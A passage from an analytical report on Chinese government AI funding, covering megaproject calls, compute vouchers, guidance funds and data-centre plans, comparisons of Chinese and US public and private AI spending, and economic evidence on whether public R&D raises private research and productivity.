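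China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the megaproject's first call for applications in October 2018, fifteen months after the plan. The call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Each of the seven tasks in basic theory could have up to three projects, and each of the seven in applied technology and two in sensors and chips could have up to two, for a maximum of 39. If the ministry had funded all 39, the average project would have received about 22 million yuan over three to five years, and up to ten organisations could have shared it.

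Applicants in applied technology had to find at least one yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state, and applicants in sensors and chips had to find at least two. The ministry set no such ratio for basic theory, which fits the economists' argument that firms have the least reason to pay for basic research. The programme still seems to be running. The Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) invited proposals for a national AI project of the same name and allowed foreign scientists working in China to lead them.

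Compute vouchers are a clearer example of how central guidance reaches companies. After a meeting in December 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, encouraged vouchers in its guidance for a scheme to build data centres in the country's west. Local governments then issued them, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). A start-up exchanges its voucher for time in a data centre, where it can train or run a model, and the province or city pays. Most vouchers are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

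The science ministry also gave companies and cities official titles. In November 2017 it named four companies to a "national team" and assigned each to build an open platform that other developers could use: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. From 2019 the ministry designated pilot cities, beginning with Beijing, following the council's instruction to run trials and spread the methods that worked. These titles cost the ministry little money, but they can show local officials and state banks which companies and cities to favour.

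### Local governments and their funds

Cities compete to attract AI companies. Shine (2018) reported that in 2018 Shanghai offered major projects up to 100 million yuan and gave AI companies access to data on education, health care and tourism. A Beijing district offered up to 10 million yuan per project and promised at least a million square metres of industrial space, according to the Beijing government (2020).

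Local officials have personal reasons to compete. Their promotions still depend mostly on visible economic activity, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, so an official gains from attracting an AI company even if it would have done better in another province. Competition also gives companies a choice of locations and lets cities try different policies, and DiPippo and colleagues credit local initiative with much of China's earlier development. But competition leads to duplication. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local officials always propose AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

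Guidance funds have similar problems. A government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, professional managers choose the investments, and private investors often join. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state investors leading some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI. But local funds generally have to invest within their own area, so a fund in a poor province may have no good AI company to invest in. DiPippo and colleagues report that more than half of local funds have used contracts that require a start-up to buy back its shares if it misses a target for revenue or a stock-market listing. These terms make the investment similar to a loan. Funds also typically last six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult hardware need 12 to 15.

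The central government has tried to correct this. In January 2025 the State Council told evaluators not to judge a fund by a single failed project or a single bad year, and allowed managers to escape liability for losses if they had done proper checks. A year later the NDRC and three ministries added lists of permitted and forbidden investments and an annual review of where each fund's money goes. The two reforms may conflict, since a manager who faces an annual review has a reason to choose safe projects that are clearly permitted.

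### A plan without a budget

In the 2017 plan's chapter on resources, the State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and to draw in money from companies and investors, but it gave no spending figure. It also listed "market-dominant" among the plan's basic principles, meaning that companies would choose technologies and turn them into products, while the government planned, supported and regulated.

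The plan as a whole was therefore closer to a set of instructions to ministries and a signal to everyone else than to a spending programme, although the megaproject within it had a budget and rules for applicants. The trillion-yuan target for 2030 refers to the size of an industry, and critics who treat it as a promise of public money are mistaken. The state may still have spent heavily, since a city that built an AI park because of the plan used money that the plan does not list. Nobody outside the government can add up such spending precisely, because China publishes no detailed breakdown of its budget by purpose and does not disclose the value of its subsidies to the World Trade Organization.

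Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Attributing all of the companies' later investment to the plan would be the mistake about additionality described earlier.

The council's description of the market as dominant seems to fit who does the work better than who sets the direction. DiPippo and colleagues describe a deliberate division of labour, in which the leadership leaves AI and other fast-moving fields to private firms and keeps state-owned companies for heavy industry and sensitive sectors. But state bodies have bought stakes of 1 to 2 percent in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other private platforms, and these small "golden shares" carry special rights, such as board seats and vetoes. DiPippo and colleagues also find that companies gain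 access to resources by showing that they share the Party's priorities, which sometimes hurts their commercial performance.

### AI Plus and the 2026–2030 plan

Later policies have put more weight on adoption. In August 2022 the science ministry announced support for ten demonstration uses of AI, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *China steps up efforts to support AI application scenario construction* (2022). The AI Plus policy of August 2025 went much further, setting a goal of 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts rather than as firm targets.

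It is unclear what the percentages measure. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, a newsletter analysis, interprets the 2027 goal as 70 percent of people in China using such products. The NDRC instead reports penetration in "key industries", which it put at over 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The next day an industry ministry official said that just over 30 percent of major manufacturers used AI, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). He described this as progress since a manufacturing initiative began in late 2025, but Xinhua had already reported in March that the figure for larger manufacturers was more than 30 percent at the end of 2025. Officials have not yet shown that the initiative made much difference.

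Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council institute, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are cost, strict requirements for data and reliability, and the variety of production processes. Better models may therefore not be what slow adopters need. The government is responding with a network of more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can test AI for a particular industry before they commit to it. One in Jinan, run by the company Inspur Yunzhou, focuses on industrial software and plans 20 demonstrations.

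The five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, made AI Plus a central part of economic policy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo writes in the same collection that the plan supports very large computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and cheaper compute for small firms. The planners also want to "explore" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, but they give far more attention to AI adoption.

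Another commentator in the collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, describes the plan's national computing network, which is supposed to pool computing power from across the country and send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking demand or electricity supply, and central planners now want more control over where new ones go. Schaefer links this to American export controls, since a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips gains more from making full use of those it has. South Korea's GPUs are half idle, which suggests that the potential saving is large. But pooling probably helps more with running models than with training the biggest ones, because large training runs need thousands of chips closely linked in one place.

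Schaefer regards chip research itself as an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. Chinese officials evidently disagree. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that they were planning up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for chip companies.

### From spending to mandates

Local governments have less money for such ambitions than they did in 2017. Land sales had been a major source of their revenue, but property developers bought less land after the central government limited developers' borrowing in 2020. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, corporate tax breaks and government procurement have all levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. The central government can still borrow on a large scale, but it increasingly acts as an investor and coordinator and requires others to pay.

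Tax relief for research falls between spending and a mandate. Since 2023, every qualifying firm has been able to deduct twice its research spending from its taxable profit. A firm that spends 100 yuan on research can deduct an extra 100, which saves it 25 yuan at the standard tax rate, or 15 at the reduced rate for high-technology companies. Across all industries, this kind of relief rose from 0.06 percent of GDP in 2013 to 0.24 percent in 2022, while direct government funding of business research stagnated or fell.

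A mandate may cost the state nothing. State-owned companies have to give newly developed Chinese equipment a trial, although the government subsidises insurance against its failure. In September 2025 the State Council also introduced rules that give Chinese-made goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. If officials treat a Chinese bid as 20 percent lower than it is, a domestic supplier asking 120 yuan will beat a foreign one asking 100, and the purchasing agency will pay the extra 20 yuan out of its ordinary budget. Such rules can help a Chinese chipmaker as much as a grant would, because they guarantee it customers while its products are still inferior. But an AI developer that has to train on worse chips will progress more slowly.

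DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether the change makes industrial policy more efficient or just creates obligations without the money to meet them. Their evidence covers industry as a whole, and AI may be an exception because the government still favours it. In December 2026 the industry ministry said it would use a national AI fund to attract more private investment. Chinese banks are also lending more to technology companies, and Triolo reports that some aimed in 2026 to increase loans to innovative firms by around 30 percent. If those loans go bad, the banks, most of which are state-owned, will take the first losses.

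## How large is public AI spending beside private spending?

Private companies now spend far more on AI than governments do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 alone. South Korea's frontier AI project for 2027, at about $3.5 billion, equals about a day and a half of spending at that rate.

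China's public spending on AI is larger than South Korea's, but it is much harder to measure because the government publishes no total. American estimates for 2018 to 2020 vary about 500-fold, from $138 million to $70 billion, mainly because they measure different things.

### An estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold (2019), who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated China's public spending on AI research in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They multiplied the government's total research spending by the share that seemed to be about AI. The finance ministry publishes the totals, which for 2018 were 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development. It does not publish the AI shares, so they inferred them from two programmes that describe the projects they fund.

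For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used data from the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 matches, which accounted for 3.1 percent of the grant money. In the foundation's own statistics for its main grant programme, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. They settled on a range of 1 to 3 percent.

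For applied research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the central government invites proposals on practical problems. They read 40 calls for proposals, which listed 594 sub-projects, and applied two tests. The strict test required a description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, and 22 sub-projects passed. The broader test also accepted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics, and 85 passed. If all sub-projects within a programme received equal sums, the 22 accounted for 3 percent of the money and the 85 for 13 percent. Acharya and Arnold lowered the 13 percent to 10, partly because many of the extra projects would spend heavily on hardware and perhaps nothing on AI itself.

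The rest is arithmetic, in billions of yuan:

Lower figure: 0.01 × 64.9 + 0.03 × 371.8 ≈ 11.8, or about $1.7 billion

Upper figure: 0.03 × 64.9 + 0.10 × 371.8 ≈ 39.1, or about $5.7 billion

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from AI's share of applied research, where each percentage point is worth over $500 million. The evidence for that share is thin. The 40 calls, dated from late October 2018 to August 2019, offered 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4 percent of the sum Acharya and Arnold applied the result to. They also came from the central government, while the finance ministry's totals include local spending. If cities favoured AI more than the ministries did, the estimate is too low.

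Estimating military spending on AI research required even more guesswork. The finance ministry's total for science and technology in 2018 included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this was military, though they thought that highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60 percent of it went to research and that up to 10 percent of that research concerned AI, which gave a rough upper bound of 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion, for military AI research.

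They had low to moderate certainty in their basic research figure, low certainty in their applied research figure, and very low certainty in the defence figure and the overall range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They asked readers to take away only the order of magnitude, a few billion dollars. But they had moderate to high confidence that the total was not in the tens of billions. This seems right, because for civilian research alone to reach $20 billion, nearly a third of all the research in the ministry's figures would have had to be about AI.

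### A general's $70 billion and a lower bound of $138 million

Much higher estimates were circulating at the time. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method. She also did not say that the money was public or for research, but commentators soon compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal year 2020.

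The confusion mattered because American officials were deciding how much to spend in response. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, a commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said in November 2019 that China was investing more in AI than the United States. The Pentagon's $4 billion and the nearly $1 billion planned for civilian agencies total about $5 billion, in the middle of Acharya and Arnold's range for China.

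Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a far lower figure, $138 million for 2018, in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and looked for Chinese civilian spending that they could fairly compare with American federal spending. The total included $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the Key R&D Programmes and $82 million from megaprojects. They presented it as a lower bound and did not try to scale it up to the whole government.

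### What counts as AI, as research and as state money

Colvin and colleagues used a narrow definition of AI, taken from the US government's budget. American officials divide computing research into eleven areas, with AI separate from robotics, and assign each project to its main area. By this rule, only 0.7 percent of the Key R&D money was for AI, compared with the 3 to 13 percent that Acharya and Arnold found. Colvin and colleagues also counted only $82 million of the $131 million in megaproject funding they examined, although other analysts had counted all of it.

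The same rule also lowers the American figure. The federal budget for fiscal year 2020 had $654.4 million for civilian projects in the AI category and another $319.1 million for AI work filed under other headings, so a broader definition raises the total by about half. Comparing a Chinese total that includes robots with an American total that excludes them would show a gap that does not exist.

The definition explains only part of the gap between $138 million and several billion. Applying Colvin and colleagues' shares for the foundation and the Key R&D Programmes to the finance ministry's totals gives about $470 million in Chinese civilian AI spending. Colvin and colleagues had good reasons not to do this themselves. The two programmes accounted for only about a tenth of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research, and they may be unrepresentative because analysts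 picked programmes already known to fund AI. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total. Acharya and Arnold made a rough estimate anyway, which is more useful to a policymaker who has to make a decision, provided that the caveats are included.

Spending on AI research is also hard to separate from related purchases. A police force that orders an AI surveillance system pays for cameras, communications equipment and staff as well as new software, and only a small part of the bill may be research. Guidance funds raise a similar problem, since the companies they invest in may spend the money on sales or office buildings. Acharya and Arnold therefore left the funds out of their main estimate and estimated them separately. They identified 48 funds with some interest in AI and a combined target of $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised no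 more than a third of this target and invested a fifth of the money raised in a year, and that a generous share of that investment went to AI. This gave $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018, which they considered an upper bound. Adding it to the research figure could double China's total, but a fair comparison would then have to include American venture capital too.

Announcements about funds are especially misleading. The city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, which some observers compared with the US government's yearly research spending. But Colvin and colleagues point out that the $15 billion did not appear to be a yearly sum, limited to research, provided by the central government or already paid out. The 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) that ChinaTalk gives for all guidance funds is likewise capital committed over two decades, for every industry they support.

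Estimates also depend on whose money counts as the state's. Colvin and colleagues counted only central government spending, while Acharya and Arnold's totals included provinces and cities. This makes a large difference, because local governments paid 66.1 percent of public spending on science and technology in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). Neither estimate includes tax relief for research. State-owned companies are harder to classify. A state telecoms company may build a data centre because it expects a profit or because officials want one. Colvin and colleagues saw no defensible way to divide the cost, so they treated such companies as businesses. The treatment of state companies was a minor issue for AI in 2018, but it now determines whether China's largest proposed AI programme counts as public spending.

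### China's science budget in 2025 and 2026

Chinese governments spent 1.32 trillion yuan, or about $196 billion, on science and technology of all kinds in 2025. This is actual spending, but most of it had nothing to do with AI. Liu reported in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元* that the finance ministry's narrower count was 1.206 trillion yuan, which is 45 percent more than the comparable total for 2018. If civilian AI research still took the same share as in Acharya and Arnold's estimate, it would have received between $2.5 billion and $8.4 billion. Officials have probably shifted money towards AI since ChatGPT appeared, and if the share doubled, the range would be $5 billion to $17 billion. This only updates an old guess, but it suggests that public research spending on AI may now be as high as the low tens of billions of dollars a year.

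China's central government budgeted 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) for science and technology in 2026, up 10 percent, according to *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026). The central budget covers the smaller part of national science and technology spending, and MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, warns against reading central targets as national ones. National spending rose by only 27 percent in the six years to 2025. Interest on debt already takes almost a fifth of the central budget, so MERICS doubts that large increases can continue.

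### Drafts and projections for Chinese data centres

Plans for data centres involve much larger sums. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC, China's planning agency, and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network, or about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year (Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026)). State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. According to Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026), the total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips.

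Officials have since given larger figures. In July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new investment between 2026 and 2030, or 800 billion a year, mainly from enterprises (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). The figure is therefore a projection of investment from all sources. In late August, the NDRC was still working out how to finance these networks and five other kinds of infrastructure, from water to logistics (Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated*, 2026). In September, the industry ministry published its own plan, with 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 (Ehangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, 2026).

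These sums probably overlap a great deal, so adding them would count the same data centres two or three times. None of them is a record of money spent. A state telecoms company that builds a data centre with its own revenue and a bank loan may not use any money from the government's budget.

### What the companies spend

Capital Group, an American investment firm, expects major Chinese technology companies to raise their capital spending from $57 billion in 2025 to $118 billion in 2026, according to Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). A year earlier, Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) gave a lower forecast for 2026 of just over $70 billion for the top internet companies.

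The companies' accounts make the higher number plausible. Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the same quarter, Lee reports, while its profit fell by 75 percent. Together the two companies spent about $18 billion in three months, or $72 billion a year at that rate. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion in that quarter, about nine times as much as Tencent and Alibaba combined.

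Forecasts for 2025 are higher when analysts include more of the state. Capital Group's $57 billion covers major technology companies. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing expected 490 billion yuan, or about $69 billion, from a group that also included the three state telecoms operators (China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025)). Bank of America's analysts expected up to 700 billion yuan, or $98 billion, from the whole country, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Private technology companies clearly do not account for all the spending, but the differences between the forecasts do not measure the state's contribution because the three use different methods.

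Bloomberg reported in June that companies in the United States had planned about $725 billion of AI investment for 2026. At the end of October, guidance from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, and Fitzgerald calculates that the four had already spent over $515 billion of it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for a total of as much as $828 billion. These figures are the companies' entire capital budgets, so they presumably include some spending outside AI, such as on warehouses and rockets.

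| Spending | Sum per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese governments, all science and technology, 2025 | $196 billion | Outlay |
| China's central government, all science and technology, 2026 | $62 billion | Budget |
| China's state-led data-centre plan | $59 billion | Draft, averaged over five years |
| China's computing networks, all investors, 2026–2030 | $118 billion | Official projection, averaged over five years |
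| Major Chinese technology companies, 2026 | $118 billion | Analysts' estimate |
| Four US companies, January to September 2026 | $515 billion | Outlay, nine months only |
| Four US companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance |
| Five US companies, all of 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Company guidance |

If China carries out the draft plan in full, and if all the money counts as public, the state will spend half as much on data centres each year as the country's technology companies invest, but only about 8 percent as much as the four American companies. This spending would therefore be large enough to affect how quickly China catches up, but it would add only modestly to the world's spending on AI.

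Dollar totals do not translate directly into compute. Capacity notes that data centres generally cost less to build and run in China, where labour and components are cheaper. But export controls often prevent Chinese buyers from getting the best chips at any price. Some of the recent growth in spending also reflects higher prices. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58 percent in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of integrated circuits imported rose by only about 8 percent.

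Comparisons based on venture capital exaggerate the gap between the United States and China. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. For capital spending by large technology companies, the ratio that year was about 7.5 to 1. Chinese AI depends more on established companies, which can pay for data centres out of their own earnings, so fundraising totals miss much of China's AI spending.

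### American public spending

The civilian research figure of about $974 million is for fiscal year 2020, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current American public spending. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts up to March 2026, according to Lee. That total includes finished products and services as well as research, and it excludes grants to universities. Recorded Future, a security-intelligence company, judged in 2025 that the Chinese central government's funding for AI was probably slightly below that of the US federal government. Including Chinese local governments could easily reverse that order.

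US government spending on AI research cannot exceed the whole federal research budget. That budget was about $194 billion in fiscal year 2025, covering every field from medicine to weapons, according to preliminary figures reported by Gowder for SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy. If AI received 5 percent, that would be nearly $10 billion, or a little over 1 percent of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' research spending, because much of their money goes to data centres that serve customers, while a researcher with a federal grant may spend all of it on research.

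The effect of China's science funding on AI could also be much larger or smaller than its share of spending suggests. The National Natural Science Foundation has awarded 460.8 billion yuan (about $66.7 billion) over forty years, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The four American companies now spend that much in a month. But the foundation's money paid for about 880,000 projects and supported millions of researchers, some of whom presumably went on to work for AI companies.

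### Who owns the computing power

Computing capacity gives a more direct comparison, because analysts can count chips without deciding what qualifies as research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The share held by governments, universities and public-private projects therefore fell from a majority to about a fifth. In 2019 many of the leading machines were still public, such as Summit, a supercomputer at a US government laboratory.

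Public computing capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of public to private capacity falls by a third every year, which would take the public share from 20 percent in 2025 to about 14 percent in 2026.

Ownership of AI compute is also very concentrated. A separate Epoch AI dataset, which tracks purchases of AI chips, shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All other owners, including governments, universities, Chinese companies and smaller American companies, held the remaining 29 percent. The true shares could be somewhat different because the dataset does not capture every owner and uses peak speeds to convert different chips into a common unit.

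China may be an exception to the worldwide pattern, but its published statistics do not show whether it is. The country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). That total combines public and private machines. In Inner Mongolia, a major data-centre region, private computing companies have invested more than 200 billion yuan, half of what the draft state plan would spend nationwide in a year. The industry ministry wants national capacity to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, which would require growth of only about 40 percent a year.

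Governments fund somewhat more computing than the ownership figures show, because South Korea rented chips for its national contest and Chinese cities give start-ups compute vouchers. When chips are scarce, though, this support may only crowd out other customers.

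## Does government research funding speed up technology in general?

Most of the evidence on public research funding covers whole economies or older industries such as aerospace, chemicals and energy. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviews about twenty years of studies and concludes that subsidies and tax relief both lead firms to spend more of their own money on research. Estimates are less certain for outcomes further from the original spending, and effects on productivity can take a long time to appear.

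Because officials tend to back fields that are already doing well, economists have looked for changes in public funding that happened for unrelated reasons.

### Defence budgets and private research

Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change military budgets whatever the state of civilian technology. American military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 2001. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used such swings to estimate how firms respond to public money. Aerospace companies get far more of an increase in a country's military research budget than textile companies do. Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's funding from changes in the national total, assuming that the industry's share stayed fixed. This prediction, which economists call an instrumental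 variable, leaves out any extra money that an industry won because its own prospects had improved.

Moretti and colleagues studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years. They allowed for lasting differences between countries' industries and for worldwide trends in each industry, such as a discovery that led aerospace companies everywhere to do more research. They also followed French firms from 1980 to 2015, comparing each firm with itself over time. In both sets of data, firms did more of their own research after public funding rose. On average, 10 percent more public funding brought 5 to 6 percent more private research. In the first version of the study, from 2019, the figure was 4.3 percent.

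These percentages refer to different sums. If a government spends 100 million on an industry's research and the firms spend 200 million, a 10 percent increase in public money and a 5 percent increase in private money are both 10 million. Military research funding for the American aerospace industry was about $3.0 billion in 2002. Moretti and colleagues calculated from their 2019 estimate that it led to $1.6 billion of additional private research spending, or 54 cents for each public dollar.

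Public money might draw in private money for several reasons. A government contract can pay for a laboratory that the firm also uses for its own projects, or for discoveries that other firms build on. Public money can also let a firm try a good project that it could not otherwise fund. Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses supports this last explanation. Officials ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, which should have been about equally good. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and led to more patents and revenue. The effect was larger for firms that were short of money. Howell concluded that the grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes. A start-up such as Motif resembles these firms more than Hyundai or Alibaba does.

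Some of the benefit goes abroad. Moretti and colleagues estimate that an increase in government research funding for the American chemical industry also raises private research in the German chemical industry. A study that compares the two countries could therefore understate the total effect, because Germany benefits too.

### American research budgets since 1947

More private research is useful only if it leads to better technology. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined what happened to American total factor productivity after Congress changed research budgets. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital cannot explain, and economists treat it as a rough measure of technological progress.

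Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research budgets of the five agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal research spending, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They found 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019, counting increases of at least 5 percent in a year and cuts of at least 2.5 percent. They read presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to find the reason for each change. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others served longer-term aims, such as putting a man on the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They then traced productivity for 15 years after the remaining changes, adjusting for its earlier path and for other signs of future growth, such as the share prices of high-technology companies.

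After an increase in non-defence research funding, productivity did not measurably change for several years. It then rose slowly, and the gain was statistically clear after 8 to 15 years. A 1 percent increase in the government's stock of research (past research spending minus depreciation) eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Part of this gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. After subtracting an estimate of that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the effect of the research itself at about 0.11 percent.

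The government's research stock averaged about 6 percent of GDP, so the return is roughly

0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8.

Each dollar in the stock therefore added about $1.80 to GDP every year. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent a year, depending on the method. The stock loses about 16 percent of its value each year, so the return after depreciation is somewhat lower, but still far above the 12.4 percent the Congressional Budget Office estimates for public infrastructure before depreciation.

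The result survives many checks. It barely changes if Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, although it becomes less precise. It is weaker without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race brought some of the largest budget changes. Reading old speeches also cannot fully rule out that Congress tends to fund research when discoveries are already within reach, in which case some of the later gain would have come anyway. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Americans both that they had fallen behind and that spaceflight was feasible. Share prices capture some of the expectation of coming discoveries, but probably not all of it.

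Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether funding defence research raises productivity in the long run. Productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in funding and later fell, but the fall could easily have been due to chance. Secrecy may keep civilian firms from using military discoveries, or the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

The defence results also raise doubts about the 5 to 6 percent figure. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, private research rose by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of military research after about five years, but later fell as much as 88 cents below its expected path. Moretti and colleagues related private research to public funding in the previous year, so they may have captured the rise and missed the fall. Military research also tends to come with orders for weapons. Each extra dollar of military research was accompanied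 by up to $1.88 of extra military equipment, and a company that expects to sell aircraft has a reason to do research even without public research funding. Moretti and colleagues allowed for each industry's current output, but that would not remove the effect of orders that companies expected later.

After an increase in non-defence funding, privately funded research rose by at most 20 cents for each federal dollar, a small crowding-in effect. Most of the additional research was government-funded work, much of it done in companies and universities.

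### Firms close to public research

Even seventy years of one country's history contain few independent cases, so *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) uses data on American firms from 1950 to 2020. It measures how close each firm was to each government agency by comparing the kinds of patents they held, then tests whether firms close to an agency became more productive after a war, a pandemic or the space race increased that agency's budget. Clancy gives the example of a solar panel maker, which should benefit more from Department of Energy research than from medical research, and most of all when the department is working on solar power.

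Dyèvre's other test uses differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications. A patent makes an invention more visible to other firms. Whether an invention gets a lenient examiner is partly luck, so these differences help to separate the effect of the knowledge from the quality of the invention.

Dyèvre estimates in the June 2024 draft that a 1 percent decline in the public research relevant to a firm lowers its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent. The estimate in the January draft was 0.17 percent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Clancy reports another version of the estimate, in which 1 percent more government research raises productivity by about 0.024 percent after five years. American GDP per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since the 1950s, so that gain equals about five days of growth at the usual rate.

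Dyèvre also concludes that other firms benefit at least twice as much from public research as from private research. He attributes about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline of public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a fifth to a quarter. One likely reason other firms benefit more from public research is that governments spend a larger share of their research money on basic research. It receives 34 cents of each federal dollar for non-defence research, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar.

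The difference matters for AI programmes because many are unlike the average federal grant in these studies. Renting GPUs so that a company can train a commercial model is closer to what private firms already do. Providing compute to university researchers who publish their methods is more like those grants.

### Researchers' pay and the price of chips

Higher spending on research does not always produce more research. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing researchers, since salaries make up most research spending and a country cannot quickly train more physicists. He found that federal research spending had raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Economists who ignored these pay increases could have overestimated the effect of research funding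 by 30 to 50 percent.

Moretti and colleagues found that public funding led to more research jobs, with only limited increases in wages. But an industry can hire engineers away from other industries or countries, so the new jobs are stronger evidence that research grew in the funded industry than that it grew overall.

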